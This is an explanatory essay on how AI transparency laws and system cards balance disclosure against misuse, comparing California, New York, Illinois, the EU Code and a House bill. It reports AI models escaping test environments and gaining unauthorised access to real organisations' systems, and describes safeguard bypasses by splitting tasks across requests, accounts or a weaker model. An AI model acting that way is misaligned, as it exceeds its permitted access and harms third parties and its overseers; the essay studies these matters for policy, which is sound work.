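# When transparency requirements for AI models conflict with security against misuse

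## What is disclosed about AI models, to whom, and who could misuse it

Transparency requirements for AI models are legal duties or formal commitments to disclose information about a model to the public, a regulator or an auditor. The information covers what the model can do, how the developer trained and tested it, and its safeguards against misuse. Some of it is also useful to people who want to commit crimes with a model, bypass its safeguards, steal it or copy it. Developers and lawmakers therefore have to decide who should have each kind of information.

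The US developer Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model, with the same weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model), but they have different safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anyone may use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

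With the September release came a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses, tests, risks and safeguards. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains, among much else:

- A test score. With safeguards off, the model wrote full working exploits (code that turns a software flaw into control of a program) in 245 of 250 attempts on an outdated version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed. The previous model, Mythos 5, managed 221.
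- A description of the filter. A probe reads the model's internal activity in all traffic and flags anything related to cyberattacks, and a second AI model then helps decide what to block.
- The border between permitted and blocked requests. Fable will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the filter blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often work.
- An account of outside testing. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards and got no working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions its testers did get one, by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and leaving the critical steps to a second, weaker model.

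A regulator would want the risk rating (Anthropic puts the model in the lower of its two cyber tiers) and the evidence for it. The regulator would probably notice that Anthropic publishes no cyber scores for Fable itself. Anthropic's reasoning is that the filter triggers so consistently that an older model answers the flagged requests. A researcher would want the test conditions, such as five attempts for each of 50 categories of crash, because nobody can repeat or compare a test without them. A criminal has little use for this information. The border between permitted and blocked requests and the account of the four sessions are more useful to him. But the regulator needs that account too, since it is the best public evidence of where the safeguards fail.

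### The things disclosed

System cards ("model cards" is the older and narrower name) often contain several of the other disclosures. An evaluation report describes tests of what a model can do, including dangerous abilities, and may be published separately or as part of a card. A developer can publish either for a model that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a model that the company kept from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

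A training data summary describes where the developer got the text and other material that the model learned from. The summary in the September card is one paragraph, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. An earlier card, for Claude 4, also listed data from paid contractors and from users who had opted in. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an effort by university researchers to score developers' openness, gave the company credit for disclosing its data acquisition methods based on that older passage.

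A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it also publishes periodic risk reports applying the rules to its current models. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

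Developers can also disclose a model's weights, which are the model itself rather than a description of it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, and cannot take back the copies afterwards.

### The audiences

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers make different decisions and need different information, more than a single report can hold. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it. When the concern is security, it works better to divide audiences into fewer groups, based on how much a developer can safely share with each.

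The public is the widest audience. It includes customers, journalists, most academics and every adversary, because anything published is available to all of them. Vetted researchers may use a model with fewer restrictions once the developer has checked their identity and purpose. Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are outside organisations that test a model or examine a developer's safety practices, usually under contract. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version of an Anthropic risk report that contains five passages missing from the public version. Regulators have legal powers to demand information, and some can keep it confidential.

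*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes to build on these differences. Auditors would see non-public material. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full audit report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The drawback is that a secret could leak from each additional person or organization that holds it.

### The adversaries

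Five kinds of adversary matter here, and they look for different things.

| Adversary | Aim | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| User seeking harmful help | Get the model's assistance with a crime or a weapon | Which dangerous tasks the model does well, and which requests pass the filters |
| Attacker on safeguards | Find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent | How the filters work, and which past attacks came close |
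| Data poisoner | Plant material in the training data so that the model learns a hidden flaw | Which sources the developer collects, when, and how it cleans them |
| Weight thief | Copy the weights and run the model without safeguards | Where the weights are, and which people and systems can reach them |
| Rival developer or state | Match the model's abilities sooner or more cheaply | Training methods, data mix, computing budget, and outputs to train a copy on |

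One actor can fit several rows of the table. A state intelligence service could plausibly fit all of them, and it may already know a good deal from spying, in which case it learns less from a public document than an amateur would. A disclosure's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what attackers could do with other sources. This risk can be close to zero for one row and large for another.

### The case for transparency

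*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. It argued that more openness would advance accountability, competition and public trust, and would help consumers and policymakers make better-informed decisions. The opaque areas it lists include data acquisition, security practices and testing before release, all of which also appear in the adversaries' table.

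Outsiders can hold a developer accountable only if they can check its claims. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, sceptics suspected exaggeration, and some noted that a rival model, GPT-5.5, scored about as well on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled all the public evidence on the dispute. If the developers had published no scores, it would have had little to compile. Users also need disclosure, because a firm deciding whether to let a model work on its code needs to know how the model fails.

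Developers also learn from each other's disclosures. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own test records, found the three intrusions, and urged other developers to check their records too.

### Information hazards and the case for secrecy

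In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) supplied the standard vocabulary for the risks of disclosure. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his types apply directly to AI models. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a capable person even without details. An attention hazard can exist even when the information is already public, because an adversary has a vast number of options to search for the best way to do harm, and drawing attention to a promising one shortens the search.

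By these definitions, the Firefox score is at most an attention hazard, since it contains no exploit and shows only that the model is good at writing them. The account of task-splitting is closer to an idea hazard. An actual transcript of a successful attack would be a data hazard, and the September card includes none from those sessions. Classifying a disclosure this way is not enough to decide whether to publish it. Bostrom leaves open how common these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is valuable.

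In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Under this rule, now known in computer security as Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key, a short and easily changed piece of information, has to stay secret. Many people handle a cipher system, so its design will leak sooner or later, and an army can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design. Relying instead on attackers' ignorance of how a system works is called "security through obscurity". Most cryptographers distrust it, partly because a hidden design gets less scrutiny and its flaws survive longer.

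The principle applies only in part to AI. It supports publishing the general design of a filter, as Anthropic did with its probe and second model, because a filter that works only while nobody knows about it is a poor one. It also implies that model weights are an awkward secret, since they are expensive to create and can't be revoked after a theft. But a good cipher is meant to withstand an enemy who knows everything except the key, and no AI safeguard offers that assurance. Anthropic calls jailbreaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Hiding a known weakness while it remains open gives defenders some time, but how useful that time is depends on whether anyone can use it to fix the weakness.

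### Three reasons for withholding

A developer may leave something out of a public document to prevent misuse, to protect trade secrets, or to avoid embarrassment or legal liability. Bostrom's typology has a separate category for each (enemy hazard, intellectual property hazard and embarrassment hazard), but a single blacked-out passage can serve all three purposes, and a reader outside the company cannot tell which of them apply.

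Different reasons for withholding information deserve different treatment because publication harms different people. If a passage would help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, the victims are outsiders, and the public has an interest in secrecy. If it would help a competitor, the loss falls on the company. That may still justify withholding it, since firms invest less in what rivals can copy for free, but the public's interest in knowing can outweigh the company's loss. If the passage would show that the company broke a promise or made a mistake, the company's discomfort is how accountability is supposed to work. Liability is a slightly harder case, because a firm that expects a lawsuit after every candid incident report will probably write fewer of them. This is a reason to give candid reports some legal protection, but only a weak reason to let firms withhold them.

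Developers cite both the risk of misuse and commercial confidentiality as reasons for withholding information. In the public version of a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) explained that it had removed some passages because they would make misuse more likely, and others because they would reveal business secrets without a "commensurate public benefit". It showed METR everything it had removed and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Without such a check, readers have little basis for judging redactions. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]" but gives neither the appendix's subject nor the reason for the redaction.

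Companies often have both security and reputational reasons to withhold the same fact. After the July incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A public answer would help someone trying to steal model weights find a way through those systems. It might also show that the company had separated its systems badly. A confidential answer to Casar would address the security concern without sparing the company any deserved embarrassment.

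Commercial and security motives can be just as hard to separate. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards that made Claude less effective at helping to build frontier language models. According to the original text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a reader quoted it on Hacker News, these safeguards would not be visible to users, unlike those for cybersecurity and biology. The stated aim was to avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break the company's terms, but the safeguards also hinder competitors. A changelog entry in the card, dated two days after publication, confirms that an earlier version described the safeguards in their initial form.

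A security reason for withholding information can also stop applying. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a lapse that Anthropic had disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, and that most press coverage had skipped in favour of other findings. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations. Announcing the lapse during that time would have told every contractor that the filters were off, which is a sound security reason not to announce it. Once the filters were running, that reason no longer applied, and the disclosure on 14 August could harm only the company's reputation.

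## What the laws make developers publish and let them withhold

Laws in the United States and the European Union let developers withhold information about a model to protect security or trade secrets, but not to avoid embarrassment. The laws differ on how much a developer has to write down, who gets the full text, and whether anyone checks what the developer took out.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only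 to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which *California Senate Bill 53* (2025, archived by AGORA) defines narrowly. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form does not count, so the act in effect applies a marginal-risk test.

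The act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, called a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights. The company has to follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not specify how detailed the framework must be, so a company could probably cover its cybersecurity without naming any system.

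All frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model on or before the day they deploy it. The report has to give the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, none of which would help an attacker much. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report. Anthropic's September card goes well beyond this minimum, and much of what an attacker might want from it, such as the account of task-splitting, seems to be voluntary.

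A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Office must let only staff with a specific need to know see these summaries.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would therefore have no duty to report the theft unless someone was killed or injured as a result. Break-ins like the ones by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 probably wouldn't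 count either, unless they caused catastrophic harm or the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

California's legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law because it believed publishing them could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 2027 the Office will also produce a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information. So few companies train models of this size that the Office may struggle to include anything specific without identifying one of them.

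### The redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f) of the act lets a developer redact the documents it publishes only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds cover most of the information that the adversaries described earlier want. Public safety would justify removing a description of a working jailbreak, cybersecurity would justify removing details of the systems that hold the weights, and the recipe for the training data could be a trade secret.

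The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But the duty to explain applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception is partly sensible, because a label such as "languages in which the biology filter fails" would reveal that the weakness exists, even with the languages redacted. However, the developer decides when the exception applies, and it has to explain less about passages it considers more sensitive.

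The act does not require the developer to give the state the unredacted text, and it has no procedure for contesting a redaction. The Office of Emergency Services receives separate material in confidence, but that material need not include anything that was redacted.

The act provides some indirect checks. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a published document does not comply with the act, or if a developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The five-year rule would presumably preserve the evidence for such a case. Employees responsible for managing these risks can also tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the act, and the company may not retaliate. The system therefore relies on somebody becoming suspicious, and insiders are best placed to do so.

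### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that, according to Cooley, removed the requirement for an annual outside audit and the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

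The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five years' retention. Like California, New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law. It is stricter in several other ways:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.
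- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's 15 days.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries.
- Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

The new office can also make rules on further reporting or publication, and the act specifically mentions sending frameworks to the office. New York could probably use this power to demand unredacted frameworks without passing another law. But the amendments removed the original act's whistleblower protections, one of the indirect checks that California kept.

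On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Audits give Illinois an outside opinion on whether a company follows its framework, but state officials do not automatically see what the company removes from the audit report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer redacts the report before sending it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer also publishes a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The permitted grounds for redaction are much the same as California's.

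### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's approach lets a regulator see nearly everything and the public much less. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted under the EU's AI Act by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the details in its Safety and Security chapter. Companies choose whether to use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission began enforcement on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

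Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of approving it. For each model they also write a Model Report, which contains:

- the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and the topics on which it should refuse
- all results of evaluations relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with the methods, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
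- every safeguard and its limitations
- the security measures that protect the model
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Under Measure 7.7, the Office receives this report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. For example, an American company might have to redact parts of the report if its tests for nuclear risks drew on classified information. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

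Under Measure 10.1, companies must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards, and give them to the Office on request. They must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

Under Measure 10.2, companies publish a summary of the framework and the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can skip it for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They remove whatever would undermine safeguards or security measures, and also "sensitive commercial information", which is probably a wider category than trade secrets. Measure 10.2 does not require them to mark or explain the removals, so European readers may not be able to tell that something is missing, as Californian readers should.

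Incident reporting is also broader than in California. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, whether or not anyone is injured. The reports eventually include a root cause analysis, with the inputs used and any ways around the safeguards. This analysis could amount to instructions for repeating the attack, so it matters who can read it. The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to everything companies send to the Office under this chapter.

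These rules give the Office a much better basis for judging safety than any American state has, but they also make it an attractive target. A single unredacted Model Report would be useful to rival developers and to anyone trying to jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and the Office will hold reports from several companies. The Code provides for a "sufficiently secure channel" for submissions, but that does not guarantee that the Office can protect the reports from a capable intelligence service.

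### The federal bills

Congress has not settled whether these state laws will survive. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

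The House bill has the more developed disclosure rules. It was introduced and referred to committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill tracker's entry, listed no further action as of early September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework much like California's and to hire an independent auditor every year. It defines "large" partly by spending of at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and requires revenue above only $50 million. This would cover well-funded laboratories whose revenue is too low for California's heavier duties to apply.

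According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would give the public the framework, a transparency report for each model, and a redacted audit report. Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill would also drop California's condition that a theft of weights or loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the government would learn of far more incidents.

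The summary lists "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a permitted ground for redaction, separate from cybersecurity and trade secrets. Developers could then withhold the details of a filter without arguing that they fall under public safety. This is clearer than California's wording but also easy to abuse, since almost everything in a safety framework describes a mechanism for preventing risk. The Under Secretary might limit abuse by setting standards for the justifications that accompany redactions, but the bill uses the word "may", so a future Under Secretary could choose not to set any.

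### One safeguard in three documents

Suppose a large developer uses a filter to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. One classifier scores every conversation, and a second model reviews those with high scores. Testers have found that spreading a request over several accounts sometimes defeats the filter. The invented versions below show roughly what each set of rules would produce.

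- **California's public report:** "Automated classifiers screen conversations for help with biological weapons. Outside testers found one method that reduced their effectiveness. [Description of method removed to protect public safety.]"
- **The EU public summary:** "The model has automated filters against biological misuse. With these in place, we assess the remaining risk as acceptable."
- **The AI Office's copy:** "Testers obtained a prohibited answer in 11 of 400 attempts, each time by dividing the request among accounts. The second model sees one account at a time and cannot detect this. We plan to link related accounts by March. Sample transcripts are attached."

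The Californian version gives an attacker a small hint that a weakness exists, and gives a journalist or researcher something to ask about. The EU summary does neither. Only the AI Office can judge whether 11 successes in 400 is acceptable, or ask in April whether the company has linked the accounts.

The Californian developer could more easily have left the weakness out. The act requires only a summary of the assessment and its results, which necessarily omits some details. The developer must publish a justification for a redaction, but not for an omission unless it makes the document materially misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a short report with no redactions over a long one with several. Counting redactions is thus a poor way to measure how much a company is hiding, and a rule that penalised them heavily would probably lead developers to write vaguer documents.

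### The regimes compared

| Regime | What is public | What goes only to government | Grounds for withholding from the public | Who reviews the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Framework; transparency report | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | No routine review; the Attorney General can sue |
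| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | No routine review; the new office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois, audits from January 2028 | Framework; audit summary and redacted audit report | Incident reports | Much the same as California | An auditor checks compliance, but the state gets the redacted report |
| EU Code, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries of framework and Model Report, where necessary | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports; further detail on request | Protection of safeguards and security; sensitive commercial information | The AI Office can compare the summary with the full text |
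| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report | Internal-use risk reports; incident reports | Similar to California, plus risk-prevention mechanisms | The Under Secretary may set standards for justifications |

These regimes all let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. California, New York and the House bill call for developers to describe how they protect unpublished weights, and the EU Code calls for the Model Report to include security measures. The House bill lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Where regulators have the power to examine a model directly, using it does not make the weights public. Rules on training data summaries are separate from the safety disclosures in the table.

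### The trade-secrets problem

Security gets the most attention as a reason for withholding information, but trade secrecy may be the larger gap in the American laws. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, Hattingh (2025) argued that companies could use the trade secret exception to defeat the laws' purpose. The article discussed bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois before the three that passed took their final form.

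His argument starts from the broad legal definition of a trade secret, under which almost any information can qualify if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. That can include training data, system prompts, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability.

Even an honest redaction can remove the information the public most needs. Hattingh gives the example of a new, efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to tell whether the test was any good. Developers can also claim trade secrecy for information that doesn't qualify. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only after a dispute, so if nobody can start one, the company's claim stands.

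Hattingh proposed barring developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. He would still allow redactions for public safety or national security. He also wanted developers to submit their redactions to the Attorney General, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. The rules on hazardous chemicals and, in several states, on fracking are precedents for this.

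California and New York adopted neither proposal, and New York arguably moved further away from them. By Hattingh's account, its earlier bill let state officials request the unredacted document. The amended act has no such clause, although the new office might restore something similar through its rulemaking power. The EU comes closer to his second proposal because the AI Office has the full text, but it lets companies withhold commercial information from the public version at least as freely as the two states do.

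There is still a good case for a trade-secret exception. Protection from copying encourages developers to invest in safety tests as well as products. Commercial secrets can also matter for security, because a training method that helps a competitor may equally help a hostile state. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the policy director of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing requirements in the June federal draft could put trade secrets at risk. This objection supports strict handling of the information more than it supports having no review.

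Another reason is the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Courts treat trade secrets as property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide data the government had promised to keep secret would be a taking, and that the company could seek compensation. Disclosing data that the company submitted after a new law had removed the promise would not be a taking. A transparency law with no exception for trade secrets would therefore invite lawsuits, and a state that lost might have to compensate developers for the secrets it made them publish.

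Hattingh draws a different lesson from the same case. If states protect AI trade secrets without limit now, companies may acquire a reasonable expectation of secrecy that makes stricter rules harder to pass later. A federal appeals court extended this reasoning in 2002, finding that tobacco companies had such an expectation about their ingredients simply because American law had traditionally let them keep those ingredients secret.

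I think this worry is real but somewhat overstated, since the Monsanto ruling also suggests that a state can change the terms for information created after a new law. Hattingh notes that states can also make disclosure a condition of a benefit such as registration, and from January 2027 New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate there.

The stronger objection is that companies can apply the exception without review. An official could read a redacted passage in confidence, without revealing it to competitors, and ask whether the company removed a method or merely a bad result. Such a review would need secure storage for the text and staff able to judge it. California already requires companies to keep the text for five years, so it mainly lacks an official with the authority to read it.

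## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

An official authorized to read a redacted passage would still need a way to judge whether publishing it would do more harm than good. Cryptographers and open-source programmers say "there is no security through obscurity," but soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each slogan is right.

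### Swire's models

Swire's model, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. A disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It can help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it.

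| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Information sharing is the hard case because defenders need the material but want to keep it among themselves. Swire's abstract, circulated by Farber (2004) in *Interesting article on security and disclosure*, gives the example of sharing between the FBI and the CIA. A list of an AI model's safeguards is probably another such case. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, notes that this information helps well-meaning users find well-protected models and offenders find vulnerable ones.

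Swire also explains why computer experts and soldiers came to opposite views. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. Someone attacking a military base may get only one try, so a concealed minefield is valuable. A hacker can easily probe a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption algorithm again and again, and learn something each time, so secrecy about how they work soon loses its value.

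AI developers have secrets of both sorts. Anyone with an account can probe the filters on a public chatbot, so attackers will probably learn how they work through trial and error, although the developer can slow them down by banning accounts. The servers that hold the weights are more like the military base, since one failed attempt may alert the defenders. A company could therefore reasonably describe its filters but keep the layout of its servers secret. A general description of its server security may still be harmless. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies' openness, asks for some information about security practices and says companies can give it with "minimal, if any, loss to security". Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other things, both disclosed enough to earn the point.

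The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people who need them. Swire thinks at least one of these assumptions often fails in practice. He concludes that secrecy suits organisations that can identify their own defenders and order them to act. Disclosure does more good when a product has many users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make users install a fix.

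In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack praised the model but thought Swire underrated how hard it is to estimate what attackers learn from each attack. A defender who guesses too low will keep relying on a secret that attackers already know. Shostack added that it is hard to know how well the underground market in such information works. Swire agreed that the amount attackers learn is often hard to estimate. This seriously limits the model, because half of it depends on what attackers already know.

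Swire's first article was about what would be best for society. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) covers what companies have an incentive to do, which may differ. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, a company weighs two largely independent motives, security and competition. Competition can favour secrecy, as with trade secrets, or openness, as when a software maker wants others to adopt its standard. When a company loses its customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers, so the company has too little reason to tell them. Swire therefore thought laws requiring notification were probably appropriate, and suggested letters to the people affected by serious breaches and reports to an agency for lesser ones.

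AI companies' disclosures fit the competitive motive fairly well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that publishing test results helps companies market their models as more capable than their competitors'. Companies scored only 32% on disclosing risks. Some of this nondisclosure may reflect real security concerns, but a company's decision to withhold information is weak evidence that secrecy makes anyone safer.

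### What decides the balance

Swire's matrix doesn't tell a reader which case a disclosure falls into. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists things to check. The paper responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator primitive by today's standards. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full model and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from software security. Two master's students published a replica to show that the delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that software security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI lacked the conditions that make these disclosure practices work for software.

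To assess how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other. If not, they ask whether attackers could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is disclosed. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had just missed it, code helps weaker ones, and weights help people who could not afford to train a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) builds on this work by measuring how long withholding a model's weights delays each actor.

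How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it once they hear, whether a fix exists, and how quickly the fix can spread. A website's owner can protect every user at once by changing a line of code. Fixing locks is slower. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He warned that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system, which would have had to happen building by building. In extreme cases the knowledge has almost no defensive use, as with a centrifuge blueprint, which helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a bunker.

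Knowledge about defences can also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to learn how to detect such articles. They ran its articles through their own detector and found that the ones that got past were harder to catch. Attackers could use a detailed description of a safeguard the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that misuse of AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no company can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. The argument is weaker for a report that a chatbot's filter misses certain requests, because the developer can change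 the filter.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question of what attackers could do anyway into a formal test of marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models, and it has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the open model.
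3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the model adds.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its test for added risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

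They also worked through two cases of their own. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people with little skill target a specific person, many run on an ordinary laptop, and users can easily get around restrictions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too.

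The second finding is now mostly of historical interest. It assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, and the exploit scores in Anthropic's September 2026 system card give good reason to doubt that. Those scores are for a closed model, so they don't measure the risk from open ones, but anyone citing the 2024 answer today should run the test again.

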